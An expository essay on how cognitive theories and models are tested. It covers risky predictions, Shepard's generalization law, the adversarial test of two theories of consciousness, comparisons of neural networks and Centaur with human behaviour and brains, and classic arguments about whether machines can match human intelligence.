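Working models do have the advantage that their flexibility can be inspected. A modeller can run a program with many settings and record which results it never produces. Oberauer and Lewandowsky did something like this when they showed that no single starting strength would make the number of steps irrelevant at every load. It is much harder to find out which results would contradict a theory written in prose, because its author can always reinterpret it.

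### Making the fit count

The most direct remedy is to predict new data. In the forgetting example, a modeller could set the parameters using the first three scores and then predict recall after eight seconds. Neither model would have any parameters left to adjust. The first predicts about 17% and the second predicts 31%, so a single new score could tell them apart.

Modellers can also compare rival models in a way that penalises flexibility. Suppose one model allows scores between 60% and 70% on a new test, while another allows anything from 0% to 100%, and each treats all the scores it allows as equally likely. A score of 65% fits both models, but the first gave it ten times the probability, so someone who thought the two models equally likely beforehand should now be 91% confident in the first. A score of 40% would rule out the first model.

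A third remedy is to measure the parameters separately. Newell admired Donald Dansereau's 1969 dissertation for doing this. Dansereau wanted to explain how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. One way is to work out 7 × 638 digit by digit, carrying along the way, and hold the result (4,466) in memory. The person then works out 10 × 638 and adds the two to get 10,846. Each step takes time, and so does moving numbers in and out of memory. Dansereau built a model of this process and ran it to predict people's results.

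The model had at least half a dozen parameters, such as the time for an arithmetical operation or a transfer to memory. Dansereau ran a series of small experiments, each designed to supply one or more of the values, so they were fixed before he simulated the whole task. If he had instead chosen them to match the total times, he could have hidden most of the model's errors. With six adjustable durations and six problems, for example, some set of durations will usually reproduce all six times exactly, although a few might be negative.

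Newell valued this mainly because it tied a set of experiments together. It also makes the test risky, since a missing step or a wrong order of steps would make the predicted times wrong. Newell did not report how accurate the predictions were, so the dissertation is better evidence that modellers can set up such a test than that a theory of mental arithmetic has passed one.

Measuring steps separately also requires assuming that a step takes as long within a complicated task as it does alone. Someone who can recall 7 × 8 in a second may need longer while also keeping 4,466 in mind. CLASSIC's makers relied on a similar assumption when they took its timings from earlier research.

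### An exact law with no working parts

A theory can also make risky numerical predictions without being a model of any process. At the symposium where he complained about twenty questions, Newell said that the data of one speaker, Roger Shepard, and his colleague Lynn Cooper made him "positively envious". In 1987 Shepard published a law of generalization, about how people and animals extend what they learn from one thing to another. For example, a bird that has eaten a foul-tasting orange caterpillar has to decide whether to eat a yellowish one. The law is

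g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here g is the probability of treating the second thing like the first, d is how different the two seem (their psychological distance), and k is a free parameter that sets how quickly generalization falls as d grows. The same general kind of exponential curve made a difference to the theories about cartoon faces.

Even with one free parameter, the law rules out many results. If generalization falls to a half at a distance of 1, it must be a quarter at 2 and an eighth at 3. A bell-shaped curve through the same first point would give a sixteenth at 2 and less than one five-hundredth at 3.

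A researcher who could choose psychological distances freely could make any falling curve look exponential. Shepard instead estimated the distances with a statistical method that places the stimuli on a map, so that pairs people confuse more often lie closer together. The method uses only the order of the confusions, so it does not assume an exponential curve. The map also limits the possible distances, because on a flat map 20 coordinates fix all 45 distances between ten colours. Shepard found roughly exponential curves for colours, shapes and speech sounds, and for pigeons as well as people.

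He also derived the curve from an argument about what an animal should expect. The bird doesn't know how wide a range of colours goes with the foul taste. If the range has width s and includes the first caterpillar, but could otherwise lie anywhere, the chance that it also includes one at distance d is 1 − d/s when d is less than s, and zero when it is more. The bird has to average this over all the widths it considers possible. If the probability of a width s is proportional to s × e^(−ks), the average is

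∫ k²s e^(−ks) (1 − d/s) ds = e^(−kd)

where the integral runs from d upwards. Shepard found that many other assumptions about the widths give nearly the same curve.

This derivation belongs to Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes and why. It doesn't describe what happens inside the bird. A one-line program could compute the formula and output a probability without storing any record of a caterpillar or comparing two colours. The law therefore supports the modellers' claim that exact statements make better tests, but it counts against any claim that only a working model can provide that exactness.

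In *If Mathematical Psychology Did Not Exist We Might Need to Invent It*, Danielle Navarro uses the law as a counterexample to the idea that psychology has no theories that later researchers can build on. Over three decades, researchers extended the law using Bayesian probability, and Navarro argues that rewriting an old theory like this can produce new insights. She also discusses the limits of the approach, and Oude Maatman cites her for the view that formal modelling mainly suits isolated "toy worlds". Generalizing from one colour to another is nearly that isolated a task, and nobody has a comparable law for how people plan a journey or follow an argument.

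### Two theories of consciousness

The most elaborate recent attempt at a risky test in this area was about consciousness, not intelligence. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), supporters of the two theories worked with researchers who favoured neither. The results don't show how people reason or remember, but the project is a good example of what happens when rival theorists commit themselves in advance.

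According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and a quantity called phi measures how far the network does so as a single whole. Its supporters think the network responsible is mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. Its supporters give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

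The two camps agreed on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing before anyone collected the results. They published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Neutral teams then ran the experiment and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. Participants watched for two particular targets, so most of what they saw did not matter to their task. The teams scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which tracks the timing of activity from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes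 inside their skulls. For the two scanning methods, the teams adjusted their analysis on a third of the usable data and reported results from the rest, applying the first remedy for a misleading fit.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person is seeing? | Passed: the back of the cortex revealed both the category and the orientation | Mixed: the prefrontal cortex revealed the category but little or nothing about the orientation |
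| How long does the activity last? | Passed: some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but information about orientation did not | Failed: the prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but did not ignite again when it vanished |
| Which areas synchronise? | Failed: no sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex | Failed on the agreed measure, though a second, exploratory measure gave the predicted result |

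These passes vary in strength. A computer could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using the electrodes at the back of the brain, compared with about 70% using the prefrontal electrodes and 50% by guessing. But only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long a picture lasted. The rules were also fairly lenient, since success with one kind of picture was often enough to avoid a failure. A false theory with four independent 5% chances of passing will pass at least once 19% of the time.

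The two main failures differ in how much they should count. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it vanished. It is hard to blame the instrument for this, because the same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere, mostly in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the pictures appeared.

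Integrated information theory predicted synchrony that the study did not find, and here the instrument is a more plausible excuse. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's supporters stressed this and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had named. Ferrante and colleagues accepted that the sampling was thin, but replied that the study provided the best conditions so far for testing the prediction.

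Supporters of the workspace theory objected to the test itself. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* (2025) argues that a study in which every picture was clearly visible could not test the theory's most central predictions, which are about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. It also counts the ignition after a picture appeared as a success for the theory, as well as its occurrence even when the picture didn't matter to the task. The objection fairly describes what the experiment left out, but it doesn't explain the missing second ignition, which leading supporters of the theory had agreed to predict.

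Other critics said the study had not tested the foundations of integrated information theory. A large group of researchers argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. The theory's supporters replied that an earlier letter from the group had "much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025).

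Ferrante and colleagues partly agree with the critics, saying that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly. Integrated information theory has a formula for phi, and Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues published a computer model of a workspace in 1998. But nobody measured phi in the participants or compared their brain activity with a run of the model. The teams tested claims about where and when activity occurs, which anyone could state in ordinary sentences. An exact core makes a theory easier to refute only if the predictions depend on it, and here supporters can give up one of the claims and still keep the formula or the model.

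Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that such an experiment tests a class of prediction rather than a single theory, because rival theories make some of the same predictions. Several other theories, for example, also locate the contents of visual experience at the back of the cortex, so finding them there gives little reason to favour integrated information theory over those rivals. This problem, called contrastive underdetermination, remains even when researchers agree on predictions in advance.

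Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They called for a quantitative way to combine results that accounts for how central each prediction is and how much error the measurements contain. They also noted that the study had no recordings from single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a later plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can place electrodes much more freely than in patients.

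## Does a model that performs like a person explain the brain?

The experiment on consciousness tested verbal claims and did not use either theory's formal model. Many neuroscientists now start with a working model instead. They train a large artificial neural network to recognise photographs or predict people's choices, then measure how closely it matches a person or a brain. The network counts as a working model because it runs and performs its task. But machines can give the same answers and still work in different ways.

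### Same answers, different workings

Two programs could add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One adds the units, carries if necessary, and then adds the tens. The other looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. Nobody could tell the programs apart by their answers. Philosophers call it multiple realisability when different processes can perform the same function.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) applied the idea to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass, but Block thought it had "the intelligence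 of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, though that processing need not be human. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had minds built on other principles.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replied that people underestimate how large the table would have to be. Even if each of the judge's messages is limited to 500 characters of mostly common words, about 10^367 messages are possible. With 50 exchanges, the table needs more than 10^18,000 entries. The observable universe has room for only about 10^185 objects of the smallest size that physicists usually consider.

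McDermott also asked where the table would come from. If human writers had composed the replies, the judge would be talking to them through a recording. The only alternative he could find was to take a program that accurately models someone's mind and turn it into the table through automatic steps that never change its replies. Compilers rewrite programs this way on a small scale to make them faster. If the original program had thoughts, McDermott saw no step at which they would disappear, so the table might be as intelligent as the program.

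He may be right, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to know how the original program worked. The table of sums would be the same whether it came from a program that carries or from one that counts up in ones. The difference shows only when something breaks. If the carrying program can no longer carry from the units to the tens, it gets 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong, while a table that loses an entry gets only one wrong.

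### An argument that runs backwards

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, used formal logic to write out an argument they found in research that compares networks with brains:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
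3. Therefore it does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. A model can correlate with human data without working like a human. A clockwork clock and a digital clock show the same time, but nobody can learn about the cogs in one by studying the chip in the other. If a model works like a human, it will correlate with human data. Inferring from the correlation that the model works like a human is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the grass is wet.

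Guest and Martin add that researchers treat failures differently from successes. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no change, yet a network labels it a gibbon. Researchers usually say that the network needs better training or some extra component, and rarely conclude that it was never like a person.

A match in performance still supports a weaker inference, that the model's mechanism is more likely to be the one the brain uses. Suppose ten mechanisms seem equally likely, and only four would produce the observed match. The match rules out the other six, so the probability of each remaining mechanism rises from 10% to 25%. More matches of the same kind cannot raise it further, because all four mechanisms would produce them.

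Guest and Martin concede that some researchers write more carefully, using words such as "may", so perhaps few commit the fallacy outright. Their paper is more useful on when generalising is justified. A chemist can generalise from the melting point of one sample of an element to all samples, because an element is the same throughout, but can't do so from one piece of wax, because waxes differ in composition. To generalise from a network to a brain, researchers would need to know which of the network's features the brain shares, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

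### Networks that predict the visual system

Vision scientists have worked hard to measure such matches. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how well they predict the visual system. The neural part of the original version used recordings from macaques looking at pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They came from 88 sites in an area called V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects.

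To score a network, researchers show it the same pictures and record the activity of its units. For each site in the monkeys' brains, they find the weighted sum of units that best predicts the response to most of the pictures, then test it on the rest. A score of 1 means the network predicts everything except noise. A separate behaviour score measures whether the network confuses objects in the same pictures as people do. The top network in the first ranking, DenseNet-169, scored 0.66 for V4, 0.61 for the inferior temporal cortex and 0.38 for behaviour, an average of 0.55.

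These are impressive results for a network trained only to label photographs. But the weights in each sum are free parameters, so although the score shows that the neurons' responses can be predicted from information in the network, it doesn't show that any unit does the job of any neuron.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a broader objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). In ordinary pictures, many features occur together. If judging by shape and judging by texture give the same answer for 95% of a set of photographs, a person who uses only shape and a network that uses only texture will agree on 95% of them, even though they reach their answers in different ways.

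Controlled experiments can help distinguish a model that performs like a person from one that explains the brain. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22% of the time. Bowers and colleagues argue that such networks explain almost none of the findings from controlled experiments on human vision.

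Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with scrambled textures, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. Defenders of the networks can therefore say that the experiment exposed a fault in the training, which researchers can fix. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) treats networks as a way of stating many different hypotheses. It adds that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform visual tasks and make testable predictions for any picture. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) borrows from Lakatos to argue that a research programme should be judged by the insights it produces, not by the failures of a few current networks.

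This is a reasonable defence of using networks, but not of the claim that a particular network explains vision. If networks are a language, a researcher still has to say which hypothesis a given network expresses. "The brain transforms its input in a complicated way" is too general because, as Guest and Martin point out, it is true of everything the brain does. The retrained ResNet-50 is more useful because it supports the specific idea that people rely on shape because texture is an unreliable guide in the world they learn from.

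### Centaur

Centaur learned directly from what people did in experiments, whereas vision networks usually learn from labelled pictures. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote it as text. For example, one transcript explains that the participant has to choose between two slot machines, then lists each choice and the points won or lost.

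The researchers left the original language model unchanged and added adjustable parameters equal to 0.15% of the number it already had. They trained these new parameters only to predict the participants' responses, not the rest of the text. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried Centaur on experiments missing from its training data. They compared it with the original Llama and with specialised psychological models, such as models of how people learn from rewards. Their scores translate into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

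| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets replace spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A new structure (slot machines with three options) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| A new domain (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such a model. These tests avoid the main problem with a good fit, because nobody adjusted Centaur to the data they used. But some of the tests were easier than they sound. For example, the training data had no task with exactly three slot machines, but it had tasks with two and with more than three. The specialised model also did little better on the three-machine task than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time.

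The most revealing comparison may be between the other two columns. Nobody proposed the original Llama as a theory of how people choose, yet it predicted new people's choices almost as well as models that psychologists had built for the purpose. Either the psychologists' models are poor, or predictive accuracy is a bad guide to whether a model works the way people do, or both.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people performing a decision task, and it predicted them better than Llama's did. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, the correlation was only 0.007 higher for Centaur on average. As with Brain-Score, these analyses fit weights from the model to the brain, so the same objection applies.

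### What Centaur's critics say

The original preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), made a bolder claim than the published paper. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. The *Nature* paper calls a model that predicts behaviour a first step towards a unified theory, and leaves the theory to future research. Helmholtz Munich's press release, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, was less cautious than the *Nature* paper. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

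Bowers, who also criticised the vision networks, tested Centaur with his colleagues. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It would also give a reaction time of one millisecond if prompted. The reaction time matters less, because Centaur doesn't press buttons and any time it gives is just text. The digit recall is a serious problem, because Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and the limit on short-term memory is one of the best-established facts about people. A language model has no such limit, since it can refer back to everything in its prompt.

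In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues welcome the collection of experiments as a resource but deny that Centaur explains anything about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Musslick, Namazova and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. Centaur predicted people's choices well, but when it generated behaviour itself, the results differed systematically from human data. A simple example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose people choosing between slot machines repeat their previous choice 90% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time if it is given each person's previous choice. When the model plays by itself, however, it will never switch machines, which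 hardly anyone would do.

Binz and colleagues had tried to rule this out by letting Centaur play three games by itself. In one, it averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. Musslick and colleagues' results suggest that such successes don't extend to every task.

The best answer to the critics is an example from Binz and colleagues in which Centaur helps researchers find an explanation but doesn't have to be one itself. In an experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how the participants chose. According to its output, they picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties.

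Binz and colleagues programmed this rule. It predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, on a measure where lower is better). They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. People had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

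A short rule that anyone can read therefore did as well as a network with 70 billion parameters. The rule still needs testing on new choices, because the researchers revised it after seeing where it failed. In 2025, Milena Rmus, who also worked on Centaur, and colleagues went further with GeCCo, a system that gets a language model to write psychological models as readable code. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that these models matched or beat both Centaur and the best models that people had written by hand. At least for the tasks GeCCo has been tested on, psychologists can have a model that predicts accurately and that they can understand.

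### Taking a known machine apart

Binz and colleagues also hope to learn about people by examining how Centaur processes information. An experiment on a computer chip suggests that this could be harder than it sounds. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. Jonas and Kording simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, so they had a complete record of its activity, which no neuroscientist has for a brain.

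They first removed one transistor at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of a similar number had no effect. The remaining 400 or so were needed for only one or two games. Calling a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because the chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors form simple components, such as circuits that add numbers, which the games use in different ways.

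Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, although those transistors' function had little to do with brightness. A search for patterns across the whole chip detected its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the chip's small circuits combine into larger ones that carry out a program's instructions.

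A brain differs from a chip in many ways, and neuroscientists might do better with tasks more varied than three games. Even so, the experiment shows that collecting more data, or even freely damaging the parts, doesn't by itself produce an explanation. Someone with a hypothesis about what the chip has to do, who therefore suspected that it contained an adder, could have looked for one and predicted that damaging it would spoil the arithmetic in every game that used it.

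### Why the mind works as it does

In *More why, less how*, Norris and Cutler (2021) think many models leave out this kind of hypothesis. They want a model to explain why a mental process works as it does, as well as how. This is close to the kind of explanation required at Marr's top level.

In an experiment in the 1980s, people listened for real words hidden in nonsense such as "jumpev". They heard "jump". When Norris later gave the same sounds to his program Shortlist, it also found "jumper", which both the participants and the experimenters had missed. The program was right, because "jumper" ends in a vowel in British English, so "jumpev" contains the whole word.

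They asked why people would miss it, rather than adding a rule to make the program miss it too, and noticed that taking "jumper" out of "jumpev" leaves only a "v". No English word is a single consonant, so a listener who divides speech this way has almost certainly made a mistake. Ignoring such divisions is sensible in any language in which a lone consonant can't be a word. Researchers have since found that listeners do this in languages including Dutch, Japanese and Cantonese, and that infants do it by 12 months. The mismatch between the program and people led to a discovery that neither the verbal theory nor a program that matched people better would have been likely to produce.

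A model based on a reason for people's behaviour can also need fewer arbitrary settings. TRACE, an influential network model of how people recognise spoken words, used 22 parameters to reproduce certain results, while Norris's later program, Shortlist B, needed two. Shortlist B assumes that listeners try to identify the most probable word given the evidence, and Bayes' theorem then determines most of what the modeller would otherwise have to set by hand.

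Norris and Cutler also use this approach to reject mechanisms that have no purpose. In TRACE, when a listener begins to recognise a word, the word strengthens the sounds that make it up. Norris and Cutler argue that this can't help, because it strengthens noise as well as signal. If the signal is twice as strong as the noise and feedback doubles both, the ratio is still two to one. (James Magnuson and colleagues reported simulations in 2018 in which feedback did help; Norris and Cutler think such results depend on how TRACE handles noise.) Learning from a word after recognising it, by contrast, would be useful. Someone who hears a sound between "f" and "s" after "gira-" knows it must be an "f", and can use this to understand the same speaker later. Experiments show that listeners do adjust in this way.

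However, two systems can have the same purpose but different mechanisms, as the two addition programs do. People often fall short of the best possible performance, and Norris and Cutler regard these shortfalls as especially informative. For instance, people read words less efficiently than they could if they used the shape of the whole word. Their performance is closer to that of a model that identifies each letter separately.

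By this standard, Centaur has a problem that more data won't solve. It makes a particular choice because its training rewarded it for predicting what people do, which can't be why people make that choice.

### From a match to an explanation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular procedure. Each step in the procedure must correspond to a specific part, or group of parts, of the system, and changing those parts must have the same effect as changing the step.

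One of their examples is a small logic circuit, which is easier to follow as a card game. A machine takes four cards, each red or black. It compares the colours of cards 1 and 2, and of cards 3 and 4, and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A second machine does the same, but compares card 1 with card 3 and card 2 with card 4. The machines give the same output for all 16 possible deals.

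If each machine is damaged so that its first check always reports a match, both get eight deals wrong. Their error rates are the same, but they fail on different deals. When the cards are red, black, red and red, for example, the first machine is wrong and the second is still right. An intervention can therefore reveal a difference that no test of the intact machines could detect, but only if someone knows which part to damage and what to expect.

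In an artificial network, researchers can make such changes precisely. Geiger and colleagues describe a network in which two units are both at zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they correspond to the first check. A researcher can replace those units' values with values from a run on different inputs and see whether the output changes as it should if the network follows the procedure. But if researchers may match any pattern of activity to any step, almost any system would count as carrying out almost any procedure. They need to restrict the possible matches, and the match they choose should also hold in cases they haven't examined.

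Nobody can intervene on a human brain this precisely, but brain damage sometimes provides a rough equivalent, as it did in Baddeley's patient PV. In his theory, the damaged part was the phonological loop, so he suspected that she would have trouble learning new words, and she did. The theory was verbal and loose, but on this point it came closer to an explanation than Centaur does, because Binz and colleagues don't say which part of Centaur corresponds to short-term memory or what should happen if someone damages it.

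Vision networks have passed a partial test of this kind. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design strange-looking images that should make chosen sites in a monkey's V4 respond more strongly than natural images do. Many of them did. The experiment tested a risky prediction about the effect of changing what the monkey saw, but not whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the brain.

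Researchers who can't intervene on the parts can still look for cases in which rival models disagree. Golan and two colleagues did this in 2020 with networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. They generated images that two networks would confidently label differently, for example as a 3 and a 7, and asked people what they saw. None of the networks fully accounted for people's answers, but those that had learned what images of each kind tend to look like did better than those that had learned only to attach labels. This is modest evidence that human recognition also draws on knowledge of how things look. Scores on ordinary pictures could hardly have provided this evidence, because the networks label most of those pictures the same way.

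## Claims about reproducing human intelligence in machines

A pocket calculator multiplies 17 by 638 faster than anyone, but nobody concludes that people multiply the way it does. With more impressive machines, people often confuse four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can do a certain task | One machine that does it | A proof that none can |
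| It does the task as people do | The same steps, the same errors and the same effects of damage | A case in which its steps and a person's differ |
| Machines can match human intelligence in general | A machine that copes with whatever people cope with, including the unforeseen | A proof that none can |
| Machines can never match it | A proof, or a principle as well supported as the one that rules out perpetual motion | One machine that does |

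High scores are much better evidence that a machine can do a task than that it does the task as people do. For example, the high scores of Centaur and of networks ranked by Brain-Score do not show that these models work as people do.

### What a working system shows

Showing that a machine can do a task requires only a machine that does it and a way to check the result. In mathematics the check can be very strict. In July 2026, for example, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz published a computer-checked verification of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem dating from 1939. The outcome of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine found the counterexample.

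AI systems now solve problems that mathematicians had not solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a public list, kept by Terence Tao and others, of AI contributions to the problems posed by Paul Erdős. It also cites a report from October 2026 that OpenAI had withdrawn some of the 722 manuscripts it had released on unsolved problems. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), referees review AI solutions to research problems much as they would review journal submissions. They rejected one because it "hallucinates a definition" of a key concept and cites a paper older than the concept.

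If a machine has proved one open theorem, machines can prove that theorem, no matter how many of its other proofs are wrong. But these failures matter to anyone who wants to rely on the machine's next proof without checking it.

Human intelligence in general is harder to test because nobody can list everything it covers. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) describe someone who plays chess, works out why the opponent left the room angrily, and later uses the incident in a novel.

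Testing a machine on many unfamiliar tasks helps in judging a claim that it reproduces human intelligence. Suppose testers draw 300 tasks at random from a large collection and the machine succeeds at all of them. A machine that failed 1% of the tasks in the collection would do this only about one time in twenty, so the tested machine's true failure rate is probably below 1%. But the result covers only tasks like those in the collection. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) sets a much harder test, in which a robot must be able to do everything a person can do in the world, indistinguishably from a person, for a lifetime.

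### What "never" needs

Listing what machines have failed to do cannot prove that they will never match people, because a later machine may succeed. A working model cannot prove this either, because it can only show that something is possible.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave real proofs of "never" in 1969, for a simple kind of network called a perceptron. The best-known example takes only a few lines. A unit has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and it fires if ax + by is greater than a threshold t. To fire when exactly one input is 1, it has to meet four conditions:

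- With both inputs at 0 it stays silent, so t is at least 0.
- With only x at 1 it fires, so a is greater than t.
- With only y at 1 it fires, so b is greater than t.
- With both inputs at 1 it stays silent, so a + b is no greater than t.

If a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training will teach the unit this task. But the proof applies only to networks with a single layer. The task is easy with one more layer, where one unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and an output unit fires for "at least one" without "both".

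Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory*, of Computation, sorts arguments against human-level language models by what each would have to prove:

| What the argument says | Example |
|---|---|
| No program could do it, even with unlimited time | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Programs could do it, but they might take impossibly long | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
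| A fast program could exist, but machines could not learn it from a feasible amount of data | The proof by van Rooij and colleagues |
| Language models have the wrong structure | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with programs that continue a text from its last few words |
| Language is not a matter of computation in the first place | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone |

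He finds that many of the arguments are really claims about learning, even when they seem to be about something else. He also thinks that even the arguments that can be stated exactly are far from proven, often because cognitive science is not advanced enough.

Bender and Koller also made a prediction that failed. In 2020 they noted that the language model GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and they generalized from this failure to argue that no model trained only on text could solve the problem. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums.

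### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case against artificial intelligence in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He was responding partly to Newell and Simon. In 1957, as van Rooij and colleagues recall, Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". He and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

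Dreyfus replied that early successes did not show that researchers were on the right path, just as climbing a tree is not progress towards the moon. He expected programs to do well at simple games but struggle with chess and Go, where no program can examine every possible continuation. He thought everyday language was beyond them. People cope with it, he argued, because they sense what matters in a situation without applying rules to a list of facts. In the book he added that this ability depends on having a body and human needs.

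Later programs undercut Hubert Dreyfus's doubts about computer chess. In 1965 he pointed out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program, but two years later he lost a game to a program. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Language models running on digital computers now translate and hold conversations.

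But Dreyfus was right that Newell and Simon were far too optimistic, since the chess championship took 30 years longer than they predicted. He was also right about hand-written rules. In 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began writing down common sense as explicit statements. It collected millions of them but didn't produce a machine with general common sense. The systems that mastered Go and ordinary language learned mostly from examples or practice.

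His main argument can be put in three steps:

1. People handle everyday situations without applying explicit rules to explicit facts.
2. A digital computer can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts.
3. So a digital computer cannot handle everyday situations as well as people do.

The second step is ambiguous about what counts as a rule. A computer running a language model does follow exact rules, but they are rules such as "multiply these two numbers", not rules about when to apologise or what a joke means. Dreyfus had good reason to think that nobody could write down rules about such things, but this does not show that a machine following rules of arithmetic must fail. Even if the second step were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a machine might handle situations well in a different way from people.

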